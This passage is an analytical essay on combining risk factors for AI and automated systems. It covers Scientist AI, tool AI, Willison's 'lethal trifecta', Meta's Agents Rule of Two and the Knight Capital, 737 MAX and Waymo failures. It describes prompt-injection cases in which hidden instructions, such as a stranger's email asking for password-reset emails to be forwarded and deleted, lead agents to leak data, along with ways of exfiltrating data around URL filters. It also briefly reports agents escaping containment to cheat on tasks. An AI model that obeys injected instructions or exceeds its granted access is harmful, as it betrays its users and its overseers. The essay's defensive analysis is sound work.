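If all possible Predictors are sorted into bands by how well they meet the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band before training has favoured some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

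Bengio and colleagues proved the inequality, but they argue less formally that C and R are small. They argue that R is small because the disasters they have in mind would require many coordinated errors. For example, a plot might succeed only if the Predictor underestimates the danger on 100 separate questions. If each error were equally likely to go either way, independently of the rest, the chance of all 100 being underestimates would be about 1 in 10^30. That chance would be far higher if the errors had a shared cause, so the argument depends heavily on how independent they are.

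They argue that C is small because training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nobody chooses between versions based on what happened after people used them. Training therefore doesn't directly select for the rare Predictors that would steer events. These conditions rule out reinforcement learning that rewards a system for the results it achieves.

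Nobody has yet measured either number on a full-sized Scientist AI, because none exists. The 2026 paper lists requirements for turning ordinary text into suitable data but gives no finished algorithm. Two weeks after the paper's date, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing power to help train and test the system's core components at scale.

### Four premises

Aguirre and Bengio's teams leave out different properties, but their arguments have the same form. Leaving a property out prevents a harm if four premises are true:

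- The harm cannot happen without the property.
- Developers can bring the property to zero.
- The property stays at zero during training and use.
- Nobody else supplies it.

If any of these premises is false, a risk formula that multiplies by zero gives the wrong answer. If each of four premises has a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

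Whether the property is necessary depends on the harm, and the authors are fairly careful about which harms they claim to prevent:

| Design | What it leaves out | Harms it is meant to prevent | Harms its authors say remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI (Aguirre) | At least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Loss of human control, runaway superintelligence | Help with weapons, scams, job losses, manipulation |
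| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) | Goals, and most ways of acting | Accidental loss of control | Misuse, including by people who turn it into an agent |
| The Predictor (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) | Hidden goals that arise in training | Disasters that need many coordinated false answers | Honest mistakes, misuse, prompt injection, unsafe agents built on top, several Predictors interacting |

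The claim that all three properties are necessary for harm is most convincing for loss of control, because a system that doesn't care what happens has no reason to resist being switched off. The claim is much less convincing for misuse, because the person misusing the system already has a goal. Passive systems such as chatbots can also harm the people who rely on their answers.

Aguirre himself writes that a tool isn't inherently safe, "merely" not inherently unsafe, and he contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger. In *Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on tools, he gives a hopeful "maybe" on whether society can manage them, provided they stay about as powerful as the best systems of March 2025. Models have since become much more powerful than that.

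It is also hard to remove a property completely. Aguirre sets thresholds instead of requiring zero: a "weak" system performs below the level of a human expert, and a "passive" one is very limited in what it can do by itself. Scientist AI can still influence events because people act on its answers. For example, a published election forecast can change who votes. Sometimes several different forecasts would each come true if published, so the choice of forecast determines the result.

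Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in an imaginary world where it doesn't exist or its answers have no effect. This removes the incentive to steer events, but the forecast may then be wrong about the real world, where people do read it. The 2026 version lets the Predictor account for the effects of its answers, and separate software chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts using written rules that people can inspect.

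A property that starts at zero may not stay there. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment in 2026 to cheat on their tasks, gaining access that nobody had granted. Training can also introduce goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their developers intend. Scientist AI addresses this by not rewarding results in training. Restricting an ordinary commercial model to make it a tool does not, since much of that model's training may already have rewarded it for getting things done.

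### Will tools lose to agents?

Branwen objects that agents outperform tools, so people who use tools will switch to agents or fall behind. Part of the argument is about speed. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process, while a competitor that removes the person doesn't have that limit.

People can make the results worse as well as slower. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, human judgement once helped a great deal. But according to Branwen, from about 2007 the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

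Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act. An agent can also learn more efficiently by choosing its own data and experiments, much as a medical trial that stops once the evidence is clear needs fewer patients than one with a fixed size.

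This part of the argument stretches the word "agent". Branwen counts a neural network as acting when it chooses which part of a picture to process or how long to spend on a question. Such choices may well make a system smarter, but they don't require access to the outside world or preferences about what happens there. Scientist AI makes some of these choices when it proposes intermediate steps that might help it reach an answer. Bengio and colleagues also say it could design experiments from its probability estimates alone, though a person or a machine would still have to run them.

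The economic argument is stronger. A competitor will probably supply the missing property by building an agent anyway, though this doesn't show that any particular tool is dangerous. Both proposals accept that this pressure exists. Aguirre proposes liability rules and computing caps to make agents illegal or less profitable. Bengio and colleagues say that only global coordination can end the race, and they hope countries will agree more easily if a safer kind of AI offers many of the same benefits. That hope is reasonable, but companies have so far kept building agents.

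LawZero has a use for its system in that world too. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes it as a non-agentic AI that would watch, judge and block the models a company already runs. This could be very valuable, but the argument for it is different, because an agent with Scientist AI as its guardrail still has goals, skills and access. No property of the combined system is zero, so its safety depends on how many harmful actions the guardrail catches. If the agent attempts 1,000 and the guardrail stops 99% of them, ten get through. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with the companies building the agents.

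### Wrapping a passive model in software

Even without competition, a user can turn a passive model into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues describe. A program prompts the model for what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, feeds back the result and repeats. The model only answers questions, while the user supplies the goal and the program supplies the ability to act.

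A user needs very little code to turn a tool into an agent, which in Karnofsky's terms means replacing "show the answer" with "carry it out". *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates five levels of autonomy with short code examples. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output and stops. At the fourth, a two-line loop executes one step after another, and the model's output determines whether it continues.

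A tool AI asked for the best plan could suggest running it as an agent, even if the user hadn't thought of that. Stuart Armstrong points out in *Tools want to become agents* that a good plan makes good use of the available resources, and the most powerful resource may be the AI itself. A Scientist AI that only estimates probabilities wouldn't propose such a plan unprompted, but a user could ask it to rate thousands of plans and then pick the one it rated highest.

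In reply, Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers and refuse the dangerous ones. They also call for laws and security measures, since they don't think technology alone can prevent misuse. Such a guardrail could work well while the model stays on its developer's computers. But once people can download and modify the model, they can remove the guardrail, and Aguirre says regulators should assume they will.

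The premise that nobody else supplies the missing property has to hold for every user. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance of building a dangerous, unguarded agent. If ten million users act independently, the chance that none of them builds one is about 1 in 22,000. An assessor who rated the model's own autonomy or goals at zero would be correct, but would learn very little about the risk from that rating.

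Aguirre's definitions partly address this. A system counts as strong in autonomy if somebody can easily make it perform long tasks without supervision, and as passive only if it would stay passive after modest changes. So a highly capable general model that becomes a competent agent when run in a short loop of code belongs in RT-3, even if the company sells it as a chatbot. This makes the rating more accurate, but it also means that fewer powerful systems qualify as tools.

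### Risks at every level of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, of the AI company Hugging Face, want to keep autonomy below its highest level, though they don't claim that this removes the risk. They oppose agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the separate warning systems and found the error.

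They examine 14 values that agents can help or harm. The risks associated with privacy, safety, security and flexibility increase with autonomy. For assistance, efficiency and relevance, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. For the other seven (accuracy, consistency, equity, humanlikeness, sustainability, trust and truthfulness), some of the risk comes from the underlying model and is present at every level of autonomy. For example, a model that invents facts does so even if it can only output text.

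For most of those seven, autonomy also makes the existing risk worse, because a mistake in one step leads to further mistakes in the next. A simple formula for this is

Risk = b × (1 + k × a) = b + k × a × b

where b is the risk from the model alone, a is autonomy from 0 to 1, and k is how much autonomy adds. If k is 9, full autonomy makes the model ten times as risky, and removing autonomy takes away 90% of the risk but leaves b. A sum with a constant term, like the baseline in the lung cancer rates, fits these risks better than a pure product. For security, a pure product may be closer to the truth, because a model that can only print text can't break into anything by itself.

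This evidence is fairly weak. Mitchell and colleagues drew on earlier research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and judged for themselves how each risk changes with autonomy. They did not measure harm at the five levels, so their findings suggest that a constant exists but don't show how large it is.

Their analysis also raises a problem with treating capability as a factor that always increases risk. Aguirre would exempt developers of weak systems from strict liability because a weak system can't take control from anyone. Mitchell and colleagues consider an inaccurate model risky in itself, and riskier when it acts alone. Making a model less capable can therefore reduce the risk of losing control of it while increasing the risk of an ordinary accident.

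## The Agents Rule of Two: allowing any two risky properties but not three

Security engineers have a rule for today's agents that, like Aguirre's tiers, is strictest when three properties are combined. The properties are different, and the rule is meant to prevent agents from obeying orders from strangers, a more ordinary danger than a loss of human control.

### Orders hidden in the reading matter

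A language model receives its user's request and the material it has to work on as one stretch of text, and it can't reliably tell which words came from whom. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page tells AI assistants to email the user's files to a certain address, the agent may treat that as an instruction and send the files. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains that he named this attack prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where people try to talk a model into embarrassing its maker. The victim of prompt injection is usually the agent's own user.

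The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for three properties that users should never combine in one agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. In one of his examples, a stranger writes to an email assistant, says that its owner wants all password-reset emails forwarded to a new address, and asks it to delete the originals. An assistant that can read incoming mail, search the inbox and send messages has all three properties, so the stranger could use it to steal those emails.

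Score each property 1 if the agent has it and 0 if it doesn't. Whether a thief can use the agent to steal data is then

Theft possible = Private data × Untrusted content × Way out

If an agent reads no untrusted content, an attacker can't give it instructions. If it has no private data, there is nothing to steal, and if it can't send data out, the data can't reach the attacker. Data theft is one of the clearest examples of the multiplicative model in AI security, because each of the three properties is necessary for this particular harm.

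Willison insists on a true zero because a small number isn't enough against an attacker who can keep trying. Companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but he calls 95% a failing grade. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Two parts of the trifecta, private data and a way to send it out, are kinds of access the agent has. The third, untrusted content, concerns who can reach the agent. The trifecta includes neither autonomy nor capability.

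All three properties were present in an attack on Cline, which makes a coding agent. Willison describes an automated process in which an AI agent read issues posted by the public. From there, an attacker could reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software and send them out. An anonymous attacker then released an unauthorised version of the software, which installed the AI assistant OpenClaw but did nothing more dangerous. The credentials belonged to a separate release process that wasn't fully isolated from the agent's process, so someone who assessed the agent by itself might have scored its access to private data at zero.

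### Meta's three properties

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta beyond data theft. Until somebody finds a reliable defence against prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent changes state when it alters something outside its own working text. *ROPE* (2026), a proposed defence against prompt injection, gives paying, granting access, editing files and deleting emails as examples.

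An agent that needs all three properties may still run, but only under supervision, through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". This makes autonomy a fourth factor. On Meta's account, the worst consequences of prompt injection require untrusted input, sensitive access, the power to act and no supervision.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches the inbox and writes replies. Its developer could remove the untrusted input by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. The bot could then no longer summarise a message from a new customer or a recruiter, which is much of what people want from such an assistant. The input still wouldn't be completely safe, because a friend can forward a stranger's email.

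Removing the sensitive access would mean keeping Email-Bot away from the real inbox, for instance by running it in a test environment. This would make it almost useless, because it couldn't see the mail it is meant to manage.

The third choice is to let Email-Bot send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. It can still read and summarise everything, so this is the best of the three for an email assistant. The user loses automatic replies to new people and has to spend time reading drafts.

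Which property to give up depends on the agent's job. Meta's example research assistant browses the open web and fills in forms, so it has no access to private data and runs in a browser that isn't logged in to anything. Its internal coding agent has to change production systems, so it avoids untrusted input by working only with material from known authors.

An agent can also change which two properties it has partway through a session. Meta describes one that first searches the internet without access to sensitive systems or data, then permanently switches off communication before opening internal systems. By the end it has used all three properties, but it can't send out what it read in those systems. The order of these steps matters, and ratings averaged over a whole day would not reflect it.

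Starting a new session is a weaker safeguard if the agent keeps notes between sessions. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for autonomous agents, reports that an attacker who gets an instruction into OpenClaw's memory files can make malicious behaviour persist after a restart. The new session may then contain untrusted text even if the agent never opens another web page.

### When approval stands in for a missing property

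Email-Bot still has all three properties when a person checks its drafts. Meta counts the check as removing the third, but that is fair only if the person stops the bad messages, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code did not. Meta acknowledges this weakness, giving the example of a user who blindly clicks through a warning.

Automated checks could be the other "reliable means of validation". Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its automatic approval mode on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, and that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. This is a very good result, but if the attempts were independent, a true attack success rate of 1 in 240 would produce no successes about 5% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same scenarios provide less evidence than independent ones would.

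The bigger uncertainty is how the mode would fare against attackers who study it first. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes an experiment in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Anthropic's newer system may hold up much better, but tests on a fixed set of scenarios can't establish that. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any automatic check could catch a malicious program disguised as a routine step in the agent's job.

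### Closing the way out

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest part of the trifecta to remove, and vendors have mostly fixed reported attacks by blocking it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional ChatGPT setting, does this. Web browsing uses stored copies of pages, which may be out of date. ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web, download files for analysis, or use agent mode or deep research. These are major losses for anyone who bought ChatGPT to get work done, and OpenAI recommends the setting only for people and organisations with sensitive data to protect.

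Even so, OpenAI doesn't guarantee that no data can escape. Data may still leak through connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features.

Two cases that Willison collected show that data can still leave through a supposedly closed route, so the premises that a property starts at zero and stays there can fail. Anthropic restricted which web addresses Claude's chat product could open, but Ayush Paul found a gap and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap. Salesforce let its agent's pages load images only from approved web domains, but one of those domains had expired, and security researchers registered it while it was still on the approved list.

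### Willison's objection

Meta first published its rule with a diagram of three overlapping circles, in which it labelled each overlap between two properties "safe". Willison liked the rule a lot, particularly because it included changing state, which covers harms that the trifecta had left out. But he then noticed that an agent with one of the "safe" pairs, reading untrusted input and changing state, may do damage even if it has no private data. He added, with some regret, that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

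*ASTELD*'s account of OpenClaw supports the objection. Stealing a private file requires both access to the file and a way to send it, but for installing software or changing system settings, *ASTELD* cites only the power to act. *ROPE* likewise treats an action that an attacker induces and the user didn't request as a harm in itself, whether or not data leaks.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers access to sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent without such access may write and communicate freely, but it can't reach any system that matters to its user's security. It might work in a tight sandbox, for example. Meta also changed "safe" on the diagram to "lower risk".

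The reply answers the objection for a bank payment, since a bank account is clearly a sensitive system. It also makes the second property much broader, because sensitive access now means access to anything whose loss or alteration would matter, which is close to exposure in the disaster formula. That makes the product more accurate, but the developer has to decide what matters. Suppose an assistant reads messages from anyone and can only edit a sports club's public fixture list. A developer who doesn't consider the list sensitive would count two properties and let the assistant run unsupervised, and a stranger could then cancel every match by sending it a message.

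The reply also concerns harm to the agent's user, but other people can be harmed too. Meta's research assistant has no private data beyond the user's request, but it can submit forms on websites. If an attacker made it post abuse or spam, its user might lose nothing. Meta lists spam among the dangers the rule doesn't address.

### Different harms need different properties

If sensitive access keeps its narrower meaning of private data, five kinds of harm need different combinations:

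| Harm | Untrusted input | Private data | Power to change things or send data |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker steals data | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| An attacker makes the agent delete files | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Hidden text in a document distorts an answer | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| The agent deletes files by mistake | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| A person follows the agent's bad advice | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

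Removing private data prevents only the first of these. Removing the power to act prevents three of them, but the user can still get a wrong answer, as OpenAI warns about Lockdown Mode. Under Ayzenberg's broader definition, any deletion that matters would also require sensitive access, but the rows about distorted answers and bad advice wouldn't change.

An AI agent's bad advice can expose data even when nobody is trying to steal it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an incident at Meta itself. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent gave a response without permission. When an employee acted on its advice, engineers without authorisation could see large amounts of company and user data for more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. ITPro mentions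 no attacker or hidden instruction, and the employee carried out the advice, not the agent. The trifecta was not meant to cover such cases, and Meta says that its rule is not enough to protect against agents' mistakes. A factor that is necessary for data theft may be irrelevant to other ways of exposing the same data.

### How many tools can act

The Rule of Two is easiest to follow if many useful agents can do without the third property. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools that were created between November 2024 and February 2026 and use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. Of these, 50.6% only read or look things up, 13.4% analyse or plan, and 36.0% act, for example by editing files or sending email.

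The share of downloads going to tools that act rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. These figures are a rough guide to use. Stein could match downloads to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers (the packages in which developers distribute the tools), and assumed that each download meant one use of every tool in the package. Agents may never have called some of the downloaded tools, and the downloads may mostly reflect developers trying things out.

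An agent usually has several tools, and a single tool that can act is enough to give it the third property. Of the 19,388 servers, 11,174 include at least one such tool. If an agent were connected to three servers chosen at random, there would be about an 8% chance that none of them included a tool that can act. People don't choose servers at random, and owners can switch off individual tools, but the share of agents that can only read is probably much smaller than the share of tools that can only read.

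Some tools that only read can also send data out. Willison points out that an agent can leak data by requesting a web address, because the address can contain the stolen text. Stein's count of tools that act therefore understates how many have Meta's third property.

The most flexible tools, such as those that control a web browser, tend to give an agent two of the properties. A browser shows the agent pages that anyone could have written, and lets it click buttons and submit forms. Stein found that general-purpose servers grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and that 94% of their downloads involved the ability to act. Often the only property left to remove from such an agent is access to sensitive data or systems. OpenAI's Atlas browser does this with a "logged out mode", in which the agent can act on websites without the user's credentials. Willison considers that mode very smart, although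 the agent still reads untrusted input and can change things, a combination he had objected to calling safe.

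## Narrow systems that act alone: Knight Capital, the 737 MAX and robotaxis

Prompt injection works only on an agent general enough to read a stranger's message and act on it. Much narrower systems have done great harm without anyone attacking them. The stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in one morning through an order router that could only split up share orders and send them to exchanges. Software that adjusted the trim of Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Both were conventional software, with rules written by programmers rather than learned from data. In a milder and more recent case, Waymo's robotaxis, which rely heavily on machine learning, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children.

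### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed its failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight's router took each customer's order, called a parent order, and sent one or more smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent.

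In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of the router, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when a parent order was full. After Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005, Power Peg could no longer stop, but Knight didn't retest it.

Seven years later, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The programmers reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would start the new function instead. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

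At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously without tracking whether it had already filled the parent orders. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, and the flag then started Power Peg on those too.

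Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It bought about $3.5 billion more than it sold in 80 of those stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it bought in the other 74. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. Its shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Getco, a rival firm, helped rescue Knight and later merged with it.

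The seven good servers had the same autonomy and the same access to the exchanges as the eighth, but they did no harm until the engineers' mistake gave them the same fault.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* recounts that in both crashes that sensor gave faulty data and MCAS forced the plane into repeated dives.

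Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off in March 2019, killing 157. These figures come from JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

Official investigators disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the software. The Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which was acting on faulty sensor data (quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that these commands were part of the probable cause but thought the crew's handling of the emergency mattered too (AVweb, *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*).

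Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the reliance on one sensor. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarises their conclusion as that Boeing was the catalyst, but the disaster would not have happened without the other factors. If so, the factors combine as in a product. But the investigators formally define a contributing factor more weakly, as one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Each term of a sum also meets that definition, so we can't tell from a list of contributing factors which rule combines them.

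MCAS acted without the pilots' approval, but they could oppose its commands or switch off the motor that moved the tail. This helped only if they worked out what was happening in time. Federal guidelines assumed that they would respond within four seconds. Courthouse News reports that Boeing had internal test data in which pilots took more than ten seconds, and that a congressional committee condemned the company for withholding it from the regulator.

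### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and stay stopped until it has finished. Waymo's cars often did stop, then set off again too early. The company explained why in its recall filing of December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates car safety in the United States.)

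Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The feature hadn't caused this trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A waiting car could then wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus, and move off to clear the way. Waymo doesn't specify in the filing whether the changed part was learned. It recalled 3,067 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. It linked the defect to 12 citations and no collisions, and had updated every car by 17 November.

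The violations continued after the update. Austin's school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By late January the district had documented 23 incidents (Education Week, 2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, noting that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. The agency has not yet established why. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026), which is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

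Robotaxis do not always act alone. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, a person in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

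### Rating the three systems

The ratings below are rough judgements on the scale from 0 to 1. The general agent is the invented one from the first section, now also given a generality rating of 0.8.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability at its task | Access | Product without generality | Product with generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's router | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
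| MCAS | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Waymo's cars | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| General agent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The router gets the maximum autonomy rating because nobody approved its child orders. MCAS and the cars get slightly lower ratings because pilots could counteract MCAS and the cars sometimes consult a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Waymo's generality 2 out of 5, which gives the 0.4 used here. They rated AlphaGo 1, and the router and MCAS were even less general. MCAS has the lowest capability rating because it could not tell a steep climb from a broken sensor. The access ratings reflect that the router was connected directly to the exchanges, MCAS to a control surface that can bring down an airliner, and Waymo's software to a car on a public road.

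The router has the highest product of the four systems if generality is left out. Once generality is included as a factor, the router's product is a fifth of the general agent's, and MCAS's is even smaller.

The same thing happens less visibly if an assessor takes "capability" to mean broad intelligence. The router would have failed any general test of reasoning, so its capability score might fall from 0.9 to 0.1 and its product from 0.81 to 0.09. But it could send orders far faster than any person, and that speed made the fault so expensive. To judge what a narrow system could do, an assessor has to rate it on the one thing it does.

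A system can also be skilled without being reliable. Each of these systems did harm by getting something wrong, and a better sensor check in MCAS would have made it both more capable and safer. For accidents of this kind, the error rate is the factor to multiply by autonomy and access. Capability, in the sense of speed and power, determines how much harm each error does.

### Which rules survive

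Two of these cases involved very large losses, so they refute the claim that serious harm requires generality or broad intelligence. They also count against any score that rates a system safe because it is narrow. They don't refute Aguirre's view that systems with one high property are the least problematic, because he was mainly concerned with losing control of AI, and none of these systems posed that risk.

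These cases are weaker evidence against a low score if the score is an estimate of probability. Unlikely things happen, and these cases are well known because something went wrong. To show that the product that includes generality ranks systems badly, we would need to know how many order routers, trim systems and general agents ran for years without trouble.

A product of autonomy, access and error rate fits all three cases, because none of these factors was near zero when the harm occurred. But an assessor needs the error rate in the situation that triggers the fault, and a separate estimate of how likely that situation is, as the defenders of the terrorism formula recommended. Power Peg lay unused for nine years, so its average error rate over that time would have looked negligible, yet it mishandled all 212 orders once the flag had started it. MCAS worked from false readings whenever its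 sensor was broken, no matter how rarely that happened.

Waymo's citations alone don't give an error rate, because that would also require a count of how many stopped buses its cars met. Comparisons with human drivers have the same problem. School Bus Fleet notes that Austin's schools reported thousands of violations in the same school year, the vast majority by human drivers, but there are also vastly more human drivers.

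The maximum and either-suffices rules would also have rated the router as dangerous. But if Knight had disconnected it from the exchanges, it could not have lost any money, and both rules would still have given it a risk of 1. The average would have fallen by only about a third, as with the invented agent without access. The SEC treated disconnection as the obvious emergency measure and criticised Knight for giving its engineers no guidance on when to use it.

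Boeing's repairs are also consistent with risk being a product. According to Boeing (2019), the redesigned MCAS acts only if two sensors agree, responds to a faulty reading only once, and never commands more than pilots can override. The first change reduces errors, and the other two limit how far and how long MCAS can act against the pilots. Boeing did not need to make MCAS less general, and could hardly have done so.

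The school bus incidents fit a product less well, because this harm doesn't require autonomy and so putting a person in charge of every decision wouldn't remove the risk, as a product implies. Five drivers passed the bus in Austin without any automation, and a person gave the robotaxi the wrong answer. A formula with a baseline, like the one for risks a model poses at every level of autonomy, fits better.

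### Do narrow systems have a ceiling?

Defenders of generality as a factor can reasonably reply that a narrow system can only do the damage its one task allows. Knight's router could ruin Knight and disturb the market, but it could not design a virus or interfere with a power station. MCAS could crash only the aircraft it was installed in. A general system has no such obvious limit, so generality may belong in the score for the worst outcomes even if bad outcomes can happen without it.

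The difficulty is that a limit on each action is not a limit on the total. Something like this gives the total:

Harm = harm per error × errors per hour per copy × number of copies × hours until someone stops it

As in the flood formula, the units combine, here into dollars or deaths. Each of Knight's unwanted trades cost about $115 on average, a small mistake for a stockbroker, but the router made nearly 1,500 of them a second. A human trader who made one every ten seconds would have made 270 in the same 45 minutes and lost about $31,000 at the same average cost. The true gap between the human's and the router's losses could be larger or smaller, because big positions move prices. The SEC says that, in general, speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

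Speed was only part of the problem. Knight had almost an hour and a half to respond between the first email and the opening of the market.

Connecting a system to something larger can also raise the ceiling on the harm it can do. On 1 August, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%, so investors who had nothing to do with Knight paid the wrong price. The same error in a router backed by a small broker's money would have done much less harm. Early-warning systems are an extreme case. The one behind the false missile alarm of 1980 had one narrow job, but its error could have led to nuclear war. That ceiling depended on what people might do in response to the warning, and had little to do with how many other tasks the computers could perform.

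Copies of a flawed system multiply the harm it can do. A single 737 MAX could kill only the people aboard it or in its path, but the entire fleet had the same weakness. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide only after the second crash, more than four months after the first, and kept it grounded for 20 months, as Flightradar24 recounts. The fleet did not fail all at once because the weakness took effect only when a plane's own sensor was faulty.

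A software release can come closer to doing that. When one driver misunderstands the rule about school buses, other drivers don't acquire the mistake, but Waymo's August 2025 release put the same mistake into more than 3,000 cars. Two later recalls also concerned the shared software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that cars on faster roads could slow down without stopping for a flooded lane, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that they could drive at speed into motorway construction zones.

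According to a headline linked in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000. If each car drove as much and made errors at the same rate, the larger fleet would pass five times as many stopped school buses, although the most harm any one car could do would not change. If robotaxis made fewer mistakes than the drivers they replaced, the average harm would still fall. But the worst day could be much worse, because thousands of robotaxis, unlike thousands of human drivers, could all acquire a new fault in the same month.

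Shared software makes repairs faster too. Waymo updated all its affected cars in 12 days, without having to find owners. But an incomplete repair also reaches every car.

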